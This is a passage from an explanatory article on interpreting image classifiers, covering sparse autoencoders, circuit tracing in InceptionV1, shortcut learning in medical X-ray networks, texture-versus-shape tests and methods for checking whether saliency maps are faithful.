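The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activating many features or activating them strongly. In the example with three features in two channels, the autoencoder could use $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ as the columns of $D$ and as the rows of $E$. For an image with only a marker, it would then compute $z=(0,4,0)$ and reconstruct the activations perfectly.

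The penalty helps select between solutions that fit equally well. The activations of the three patches above have a second exact factorisation, in which each concept is one channel. With directions of length 1, the amounts add up to 13.7 in the first solution and 16 in the second, so the penalty favours the first. This is an advantage only if the network's real features are sparse.

The penalty also distorts the result. Suppose a single feature of strength $f$ is present. The autoencoder minimises $(f-z)^2+\lambda z$, and the best value of $z$ is $f-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=1$, a strength of 4 becomes 3.5, and a strength of 0.4 becomes 0. A larger $\lambda$ gives shorter explanations but loses more faint features, which could matter a great deal for a network used to detect early signs of disease. Shi and colleagues describe several variants that reduce the problem.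 One, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each input.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, with two to eight times as many features as channels. The training data came from ten positions in each ImageNet image. Most positions, such as plain backgrounds, produce small activations, so Gorton sampled positions with large activations more often. Gorton interpreted features by looking at synthetic images and at images from ten levels of activation.

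The clearest result is about curve detectors, probably the best-studied units in this network. Each responds to curves in one orientation, but the earlier catalogue had no detectors for some orientations. Gorton tested the autoencoder's features with artificial curves of many orientations and sizes. Some features matched the known units, and others responded to curves in the missing orientations. The network had apparently already represented these curves, but as combinations of units.

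Gorton also split up polysemantic units. One unit that Olah and colleagues had been unable to categorise contributed to features for brightness gradients in various directions, colour contrast and more complex patterns. Another unit responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder divided it into two ordinary curve detectors and a leftover feature that still responded to both orientations. Gorton suspected that the leftover feature was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. The leftover feature became weaker, while the ordinary curve detectors became stronger.

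These are selected examples, and Gorton says the paper does not defend the general trend systematically. The curve result is still convincing, because the artificial curves test it without relying on anyone's impression of a few pictures.

One of Gorton's assumptions also proved doubtful. InceptionV1 divides its layers into branches with filters of different widths. In two layers, Gorton had trained the autoencoder on only one branch. Later autoencoders trained on all branches showed that many features are spread across them, so a single-branch autoencoder misses part of what the layer has learned. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) continues this research and concludes that understanding the whole network will take much more work.

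### Connecting a feature to one decision

A patient can't tell from a list of features which of them mattered for their own X-ray. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) address this in *From attribution maps to human-understandable explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. Their method adapts layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score back through the network to the pixels. In a chosen layer, it lets only one channel's relevance through at a time, which produces a separate attribution map for each channel. The method shows each map next to example images for that channel.

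This helps with the case in which the marker lies on top of the opacity in the bottom right corner of the toy X-ray. An ordinary map, in units of the score, splits into one part for each channel:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0&3.5\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.5\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The separate maps show that one channel supplied 3 of the 4 points, and the example images for that channel would all contain markers.

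Achtibat and colleagues choose a channel's example images by relevance, which is how much the channel contributed to an output, instead of by activation. If a channel responds to both cats and cars, the examples chosen for its contribution to a car class should mostly show cars. This makes a polysemantic channel easier to interpret in a single decision, though it doesn't separate the channel's meanings.

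A layer can have hundreds of channels, and someone still has to look through the examples for all of them. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates much of this work. SemanticLens collects example images for every unit and uses a model such as CLIP to turn them into a list of numbers that represents their meaning. CLIP can turn text into the same kind of list, so an analyst can type "metal marker" and find the units whose examples match it best.

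The analyst can also compare two networks, or sort units into expected and unexpected ones. Dreyer and colleagues sorted the units of a melanoma-detection network using the criteria dermatologists check in a mole: asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolution. Units that fit none of these criteria but influence the output deserve a closer look, so the analyst can find unexpected features without having to guess them first. As with the automatic naming of units, though, a general-purpose CLIP may work poorly on medical images. Polysemantic units are difficult here too, because if a unit responds to both cat faces and car fronts, the average of the two represents neither.

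### Tracing circuits in InceptionV1

All these methods identify features but don't explain how the network computes them. Olah and colleagues tried to work this out for InceptionV1 by studying circuits, which are small groups of features and the weights that connect them. Once researchers know what the units at both ends of a weight detect, they can interpret the weight.

The full curve detectors take their input mainly from simpler line and curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights between a simple detector and a full one of the same orientation form a five-by-five grid, in which the positive weights trace the shape of a curve. The full detector therefore responds when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. The weights from simple detectors of the opposite orientation are negative. To check this account, Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand to match it, and the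 resulting units behaved much like the originals. This is unusually strong evidence, because a mistaken description would probably have produced units that behaved differently.

Researchers traced another circuit across four layers. It detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate paths, which inhibit each other. The network then combines the paths into units that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

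Most of the circuits the researchers studied contained only a few features, often fewer than a dozen. Even for the curve detectors, they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. After thousands of hours of studying units, they wrote that they had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model. Polysemantic units were a major obstacle because, if a unit with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible connections.

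Sparse autoencoders may remove this obstacle, but the amount of work is still an obstacle. Lindsey (2026) wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a network's mechanisms has proven difficult.

### Whether the features are really there

A common objection is that different runs find different features. K-means, matrix factorisation and autoencoders usually start from random numbers, and several solutions may fit about equally well. Most of the evidence comes from language models. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues, who trained two autoencoders on the same activations from different starting points. For 94% of the features in the first, the second had a similar direction.

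Shi and colleagues also cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the features that recur carry most of the information relevant to the network's predictions. The unstable features each had a weak effect, but as a group they tended to occupy the same part of the activation space in every run. The two exact factorisations of the X-ray patches show how this can happen, since they describe the same two-dimensional space using different directions. An analyst can therefore repeat the search several times and put more trust in what recurs. But recurrence doesn't prove that the network uses a feature, because the method could make the same mistake every time.

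A set of similar-looking images is weak evidence that a direction has any special role in the network, because people also see patterns in what activates random directions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which annotators looked at the sentences that most activated a unit or a random direction in a language model. The annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for units and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences.

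Another objection is that the analyst sets the number of concepts. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a tool that runs ACE, sorts segments into 10 concepts by default, but users can change this and every other parameter. Boubekki and Clemmensen used five or ten prototypes per class, and Akash and colleagues used 25 concepts. When they tried 10, 25, 50 and 100, their deletion score rose from 0.860 to 0.956, so choosing the number by this score would have meant choosing the longest list.

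The autoencoder's loss doesn't indicate the right number of features. Shi and colleagues report a calculation by Makelov and colleagues showing that, for artificial data with two true features, an autoencoder with 1,000 features could achieve a lower loss than the best one with two.

The sparsity penalty can also merge features that belong together in a hierarchy. Suppose one feature represents metal objects and another represents markers, which are always metal. If both have strength 1 and lie at right angles, describing a marker with both adds 2 to the penalty, whereas using a single combined direction adds only 1.41. The autoencoder may therefore learn a "metal" feature that does not activate when the metal object is a marker. An analyst who looked only at the images that activate this feature would conclude that it has nothing to do with markers.

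There may be no single right number of features. "Dog" and "poodle" can both describe something the network represents, just as a map can show countries or towns. Some newer autoencoders learn short and long lists of features together, with the short list forming the start of the long one. Shi and colleagues cite a test on a language model in which this method reduced the share of cases where a general feature failed to activate from 0.49 to 0.05. This result cannot show that the network itself organises its features in this way.

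The number of concepts also matters less if the analyst treats the results as suggestions to test. If a direction seems to represent markers, the analyst can detect a false alarm by covering the markers and measuring the change in the score, however many concepts the search used. No such test can recover a feature that the search missed. Someone looking for unexpected features in a pneumonia network should therefore start with a longer list than seems necessary, even though more of its entries will be duplicates or noise.

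## Finding shortcuts the network took from its data

A single explanation rarely reveals a shortcut. If one heat map highlights the corner of an X-ray, that could be noise, but if hundreds do, the corner probably contains something that the network uses. An analyst therefore searches the explanations for many images for evidence that should not matter, and forms a hypothesis about the feature behind it. The analyst then changes only that feature in the images and measures how much the score changes. This test is needed because the explanations suggest where the evidence is, but don't show whether the suspected feature is the cause.

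### Sorting thousands of attribution maps

Joseph Janizek, who helped to audit a group of COVID-19 detectors, told the Allen School (2021) that problems "only become clear once you look at many images". But few people can study thousands of heat maps attentively. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, therefore have a computer sort the maps first. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), takes one class at a time:

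1. Compute an attribution map for every image, using layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps by spectral clustering.
4. Check whether the groups are clearly separate, and look at a few maps from each.

Here is a simplified example of steps 3 and 4. Suppose there are four maps, two with the evidence in a corner and two with the evidence in the lungs. Maps of the same kind have a similarity of 1, and maps of different kinds have a similarity of 0.1. The computer puts these numbers into a matrix:

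$$L=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&-1&-0.1&-0.1\\-1&1.2&-0.1&-0.1\\-0.1&-0.1&1.2&-1\\-0.1&-0.1&-1&1.2\end{pmatrix}$$

Each diagonal entry of the matrix is the sum of one map's similarities to the others, and each other entry is the negative of the similarity between two maps. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. Two small eigenvalues followed by a jump indicate two groups.

In the best-known result, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a Fisher vector classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. A Fisher vector classifier is an older kind of model that summarises many small measurements of the image and does not learn layers of filters. SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector classifier's maps for "horse" into four groups. The evidence lay on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and similar surroundings in another, and on a tag naming the source of the photograph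 in the other two. The tag appears on about a fifth of the horse pictures.

Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's prediction of "horse", and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The neural network in the comparison did not rely on the tag, although the example is sometimes described as a neural network's mistake. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider, and removing the tag left its output virtually unchanged.

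The network had learned a different shortcut, treating plain blue padding as evidence for an aeroplane. It accepts only square images, so software pads the borders, and in pictures of aeroplanes the padding is mostly plain blue. The researchers missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by eye, and noticed it only after SpRAy found sharply separated groups for "aeroplane". Changing the way the software padded the images strongly affected the network's output.

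Lapuschkin and colleagues call such behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. SpRAy can't find every case. It compares maps by where the evidence lies, which is presumably why the tag formed one group for upright pictures and another for wide ones. A tag that could appear anywhere, or a shortcut spread over the whole picture, might not form a group at all. Checking the eigenvalues by hand also takes too long when there are many classes, so *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) ranks the classes automatically by how cleanly their groups separate.

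### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia classifiers that resemble the toy network. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. A network that recognises the hospital can therefore guess the label well without using any information about the lungs.

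Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both hospitals combined. Its AUC was lower on new images from each hospital separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH, and it was 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the combined images only by the hospital they came from, without looking at their content, gives an AUC of 0.861.

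The network trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. This shows that the images contain information about the hospital, but a network trained to detect pneumonia might not use it. To test whether it does, the researchers assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had the same overall rate of pneumonia, but the researchers varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

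| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there were labeled as pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital as evidence of the disease.

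The COVID-19 detectors of 2020 could use an even easier shortcut. Developers often took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such detectors using 408 positive X-rays from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. On X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain, the detectors lost half their predictive performance. Detectors trained on the Valencian X-rays also did much worse on the other dataset, even though their positive and negative images came from the same region.

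Attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the letters that mark left and right, the edges of the image, or the shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays to test whether such features affected the predictions. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700.

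Pasting a patch into an image can change a network's output whatever the patch contains, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the markers. Only four had a larger effect than the marker on the negative image, and none did on the positive image. This control makes the result convincing for these X-rays, but a few edited images aren't enough to establish how often markers determined the network's output.

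Good results in Valencia would not have ruled out shortcuts either. Networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, and the differences in patient positioning were similar in both datasets. Some of the performance that remained in Valencia may therefore also have come from shortcuts.

### Texture against shape

Sometimes the suspected shortcut is a whole type of feature, such as texture. The progression from edges to parts to objects suggests that convolutional networks recognise things by their shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used a style-transfer program to make 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, and had people and four networks sort them into 16 categories.

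Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose the shape 22.1% of the time, and AlexNet, which had the highest share of any network, chose it 42.9% of the time.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the test was unbalanced. The texture often covered the background as well as the object, which gave the network more of it to detect. It also contained colours and pieces of shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

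Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one cue at a time. They cut pictures into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt overall shape, and used a six-by-six grid to disrupt local shape. They smoothed the pictures to reduce texture and converted them to grey to remove colour. The table shows what share of their original accuracy people and networks retained.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
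|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |

They conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. But by their own measurements on a sample of ImageNet pictures, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, while the finer shuffling left only about 18% of the shape. The networks may have coped better with reduced texture partly because more of it remained.

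The two designs also measure different things. A conflict test shows which cue the network follows when two disagree, even if it could classify well without that cue. Suppression measures how much accuracy depends on a cue, but it underestimates the cue's importance when another cue duplicates it, as occlusion does when an X-ray has two markers. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as texture, since Geirhos and colleagues include a pattern of many small bottles, although each bottle has a shape. Both results are consistent with a network that responds to small patterns and makes less use of their arrangement.

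Such findings don't necessarily hold for other kinds of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images, it depended more on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have none. On aerial and satellite images, it depended more on texture.

### Counterfactual images

Swapping markers only occurs to someone who already suspects the markers. With a counterfactual image, a computer searches for a change that would alter the network's answer, and the analyst then looks at what has changed. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who proposed counterfactuals as explanations for people affected by a decision, define the search as

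$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $x'$ is the changed one, $y'$ is the desired output and $d$ measures the size of the change. The first term pulls the output towards $y'$, and the second keeps $x'$ close to $x$. In practice, the computer raises $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$.

This works well for a loan application with a dozen entries, but the smallest change to an image usually means nothing to a person. Suppose a network gives a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels a score of 2, and raising any one pixel from black to white would change the score by 0.02, up or down depending on the pixel. Shifting each of the 50,176 pixels by 0.002 of that range, in the direction that lowers the score, takes off 50,176 × 0.02 × 0.002, or about 2 points, which brings the probability down to 0.5. Nobody could see the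 difference between the two images. Researchers call such altered images adversarial examples. They show how sensitive the network is, but a patient or doctor can't do anything with them.

One solution is to let an image generator make the changes, so that the result still looks like an X-ray. The computer can search over the generator's input instead of the pixels, as Nguyen and colleagues did to visualise units. DeGrave and colleagues used CycleGAN, which trains one generator $G$ to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and another, $F$, to do the reverse. Two further networks try to tell the results from real X-rays, which pushes the generators towards realistic images. The training also demands that a round trip restores the original:

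$$F(G(x))\approx x$$

This discourages changes unrelated to the difference between the two groups. The generators altered the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and changed the image borders. The detectors reliably assigned the altered X-rays to the opposite class.

However, CycleGAN learned from the two groups of X-rays, not from the detectors. Its pictures show what distinguishes the groups, which may include differences that a particular detector ignores. The changes together were enough to reverse the detectors' answers, but this doesn't show which changes mattered. To find that out, the analyst still has to edit one feature at a time, as in the marker swap.

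### Changing concepts inside a deepfake detector

An analyst can also change a feature in the network's activations without changing the image. Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) did this in *Why Fake?* with a convolutional network that detects deepfakes, which are faces forged by AI. They learned 16 concepts from its activations, each with two directions. The first direction is used to detect the concept. The network represents the concept along the second, so moving the activations along the second adds or removes the concept.

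To test whether the detector uses these concepts, the researchers replaced one image's concept amounts with those of a second image and ran the rest of the network. In 87.34% of cases, the detector's answer matched its answer for the second image. In one example, the answer changed from fake to real after the researchers removed concepts such as "fake mouth" and "fake skin" and added "real eyes". Across 20 images, half of which the detector had originally misclassified, the scores moved in the intended direction on average.

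Vanian and colleagues also corrected 99.8% of the misclassified images by adding or removing concepts. They knew the right answer and chose changes that would favour it, which makes the figure less impressive. A comparison with random directions would help show how much the learned concepts contribute.

A name like "fake mouth" also gives only the location of the evidence and the answer it supports, not what is wrong with the mouth. The concept "fake nose" appeared in 91.4% of test images made with one forgery technique, DeepFakes, but in only 3.1% of those made with another, NeuralTextures. The detector may therefore be partly recognising traces of particular techniques, which would be a shortcut if newer forgeries leave different traces.

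### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Confirming a suspected shortcut is much easier than finding an unsuspected one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built shortcuts into networks and checked whether explanations revealed them. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of training images.

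A network's spurious score measures its reliance on the added feature. The score is the probability that adding the feature to an image makes the network predict the associated class, given that it predicted a different class before. Networks scoring above 0.85 counted as using the shortcut, and networks scoring below 0.1 for every added feature counted as normal.

Attribution maps highlighted the tag when the analyst knew about it and looked at images that contained it, but they also highlighted it in normal networks. In the hand X-rays, the similarity between the map and the tag's location was 0.65 to 0.81 for networks that used the tag, depending on the attribution method, and 0.46 to 0.61 for networks that didn't. In the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the normal network (0.76) than in the one that used the tag (0.71). TCAV, which tests for a named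 concept, gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes, but only when the researchers tested for them. Neither kind of method reliably detected the blur.

The toy network shows why images without the shortcut don't help to detect it. On an X-ray with no marker, channel B is zero everywhere, so the class activation map $A+3B$ equals $A$. A network that ignores the marker and has the score $\text{mean}(A)-2$ would produce the same map.

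Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network. About half had trained a machine learning model. Without explanations, the median rating for networks that had learned a shortcut was 4. Among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, SmoothGrad, TCAV and a method that ranks influential training images each lowered it to 3, so people had some doubt but did not reject the network. The rating fell to 2 only among people who had been warned and saw TCAV results.

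*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful and argues that some post hoc explanations may be effective even when nobody knows the shortcut in advance. SpRAy did reveal the aeroplane padding, and Ghorbani and colleagues found the basketball jerseys by clustering pieces of images. But both features were visible and common in the images examined, and we can't tell from these successes how many shortcuts the same methods missed.

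Knowing how the data were produced may help more than another attribution method. In a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) dataset, many patients already have a chest tube as treatment, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the disease. An analyst can list possible shortcuts with the hospital staff and train a separate network to predict each one from the images. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the department within Mount Sinai, and it distinguished emergency X-rays from inpatient ones without error. They discovered only afterwards that the departments used different manufacturers' machines and that the emergency images were stored with black and white inverted.

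### Repairing the network and checking the repair

Removing the feature from the images, for example by covering every marker before training again, may not be enough to stop the network from using a shortcut. In the network that recognised hospitals, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells in the last layer could each identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty. With the markers gone, a network could still use many other traces of the hospital.

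Better data deals with all these traces at once. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave and Janizek advise having every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, and having clinicians help identify likely shortcuts. If all positive cases come from one source, there may be no substitute for new data. A popular family of corrections trains the network to ignore an image's source, but DeGrave and colleagues point out that this is impossible when source and diagnosis coincide perfectly.

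Developers can also keep the feature but make it uninformative. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape in 81% of its decisions on the conflict pictures, up from 22%. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1% to 60.2%, but training on both kinds of picture and finishing with ordinary ones brought it to 76.7%. This repair makes sense only if the feature is a shortcut. Burgert and colleagues cite a warning that pushing medical networks towards shape may be counterproductive, because texture and colour can be part of the diagnosis.

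A developer who has located the feature inside the network could switch it off. In the toy network, setting the weight of channel B to 0 lowers the example X-ray's score to −1, just as covering the marker does, so the network no longer detects a pneumonia that is visible in the picture. The constant of −2 suited scores that included the marker's contribution, so the developer would have to retrain at least the last layer.

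To check a repair, the developer should repeat the experiment that exposed the shortcut. Adding a marker to X-rays without one should now hardly change the network's output, and the developer can compare Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score before and after the repair. The developer should also test the network on cases where the shortcut would give the wrong answer, such as healthy patients with a marker and pneumonia patients without one. A clean-looking heat map is not enough, because the maps did a poor job of separating normal networks from faulty ones. Searching again for other shortcuts is also worthwhile, since the network may now rely on another trace of the hospital instead of the marker.

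Accuracy on the original test set is a poor guide to whether a network relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut works there too. A developer who checks only that set could reject a change that reduces this reliance. When Zech and colleagues equalised the pneumonia rates of the two hospitals, the AUC on those hospitals' images fell to 0.739, from 0.899 in the set with the most unequal rates, while the AUC on images from Indiana rose from 0.641 to 0.732.

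## Checking that an explanation is true of the network

An explanation can look convincing and still be wrong about the network. Analysts do not know which features the network used, so they have to test explanations indirectly. They can damage the network and see whether the explanation changes, damage the image and see whether the network's score changes, or use a task whose correct explanation is known. Each test can mislead, and the tests give conflicting results for some of the most common explanation methods.

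Comparing a map with a person's outline of the object cannot replace these tests. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a network recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, a map that correctly highlights the road would score lower.

### Randomising the weights

If a map explains what a network has learned, destroying what it has learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this in two ways. First, they replaced the weights of Inception v3 with random numbers, starting at the output and working down through 17 blocks of layers, and redrew the maps after each block. Second, they shuffled the labels of small training sets and trained networks on them until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. They then compared the maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

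The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did its product with Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had proposed for showing details such as stripes. The maps from these two failed methods hardly changed even when every weight was random, so a developer can't use them to find out what the network learned in training.

The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge filter, and a very small network shows how this can happen. Suppose the network slides one random filter of three by three weights over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Away from the borders, the gradient at pixel $p$ is

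$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_p}=\sum_{d}w_d\,a_{p-d}$$

Here $d$ runs over the filter's nine cells, measured from its centre, $w_d$ is the weight in each cell, and $a$ is 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly lit area, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, so the edge shows up in the map even though the filter has learned nothing.

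Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In a photograph of a bird, the bird remained visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been given random weights, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. But the signs changed, and when Adebayo and colleagues kept them, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. If the toy network's weights changed from 1 and 3 to −1 and −3, all the evidence for pneumonia would become evidence against it, but a map of absolute values would stay the same. The test should therefore compare signed values.

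*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the experiment and found that randomizing the weights changed the explanations from every method that leaves the backward pass unmodified.

### Why a larger change is not a better result

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) advises against ranking explanation methods by how much their maps change when the network's weights are randomized. In its experiments, maps from guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP changed less than those from the gradient methods. But the patches these methods ranked highest mattered more to the network's output, as the researchers found by replacing the top 30 in each image with blurred copies.

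Part of the reason is noise. A common measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, compares them patch by patch and contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero, so the factor is also near zero, which counts as a large change. A program that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore score very well. Plain gradients are noisy, and the noise alone improves their score.

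The other reason is that some of the map should survive. If the lower layers are intact and don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, a faithful map shouldn't highlight the lake, whatever the layers above do. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. In the toy network, the marker's activation is 4 and the opacity's is 2. If both weights are drawn at random from the same bell curve centred on zero, the marker's quarter still has the largest absolute share about 70% of the time, and the empty quarter always gets 0.

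Some networks, such as ResNet, have connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals. A faithful explanation map should then stay similar too.

Several members of this group had developed LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome. Their argument about noise is sound regardless, and they accept the principle that maps should depend on the weights. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has an effect. That seems right, but guided backpropagation still fails the test when used this way, because its maps also stayed much the same when every layer was randomised.

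### Deleting what the map ranks highest

A deletion test removes parts of the image, from most to least important on the map, and records the network's output after each step. If the map is right, the output should fall quickly, so a lower average output indicates a better map. The toy network's map gives 3 to the top left quarter, 0.5 to each quarter on the right and 0 to the bottom left.

| Order of removal | Scores, from the full image to a blank one | Average |
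|---|---|---|
| The map's order | 2, −1, −1.5, −2, −2 | −0.9 |
| Random order, averaged over all orders | 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 | 0 |
| Reverse of the map's order | 2, 2, 1.5, 1, −2 | 0.9 |

The map does much better than chance here. The average of −0.9 would mean little without the random order for comparison, because it depends on the network's range of scores as much as on the map.

An insertion test starts with a blank or blurred image and adds the most important parts first, so a high average score is good. If both tests use the same filling, inserting in the map's order produces the same images as deleting in the reverse order. In practice the fillings often differ. Petsiuk and colleagues start insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges to distort the network's output, but they delete with a constant colour, because a network can often infer the content of a small blurred patch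 from its surroundings.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its first and most informative steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from it. Sharply concentrated maps tend to do well in deletion and spread-out maps in insertion, so a developer who reports only one test may have chosen the one that makes their map look better.

Both tests check only the order in which the map ranks the parts of the image. A map that gave the marker 1.4 points and each opacity quarter 1.3 would produce the same deletion curve as the correct map, even though it would put the marker's share at 35% instead of 75%. If an explanation gives a percentage for a part, the analyst also has to remove that part alone and check that the score falls by the stated amount. If the evidence is duplicated, as in the earlier example with two markers, the analyst has to remove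 all the copies together.

### Damaged images and retraining

The usual objection to deletion is that an X-ray with grey holes is unlike anything in the training data. The score may fall because the network has lost evidence or because it has never seen a grey hole. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how serious this problem is by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on normal photographs classified 0.5% of the damaged ones correctly, compared with 76.68% of the undamaged ones. A ResNet-50 trained on damaged photographs classified 63.53% of them correctly. Most of the information was evidently still there, and the first network couldn't handle the damage.

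Hooker and colleagues therefore proposed to remove and retrain, or ROAR for short:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the damaged images and measure their accuracy on damaged test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels.

Removing the pixels that a good map marks as important should lower accuracy faster than removing pixels at random. Maps from the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation failed this test, and they did no better than an edge filter. Squaring their values, so that strong negative evidence also counts as important, made them only slightly better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better. The full study trained five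 networks on each of 540 modified datasets, which is more training than most people who have to explain a decision could do.

Retraining also means that ROAR tests a different network from the one that made the decision. Suppose the pneumonia network relies mostly on the marker, and a correct map leads the analyst to remove all markers. The retrained network can learn to use the opacity instead and may be just as accurate, so ROAR would give the correct map a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone, which is one reason for testing several levels of removal. ROAR is better at showing which pixels contain information about the label than which of them a particular network used.

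The shape of the removed region also matters. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed half of each picture in a set of bird photographs without using a network to choose the pixels. A retrained network was right 71% of the time when the removed pixels were scattered, but only 28% of the time when they formed a single, randomly placed rectangle. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a network can infer scattered missing pixels from those around them, but not a large missing block.

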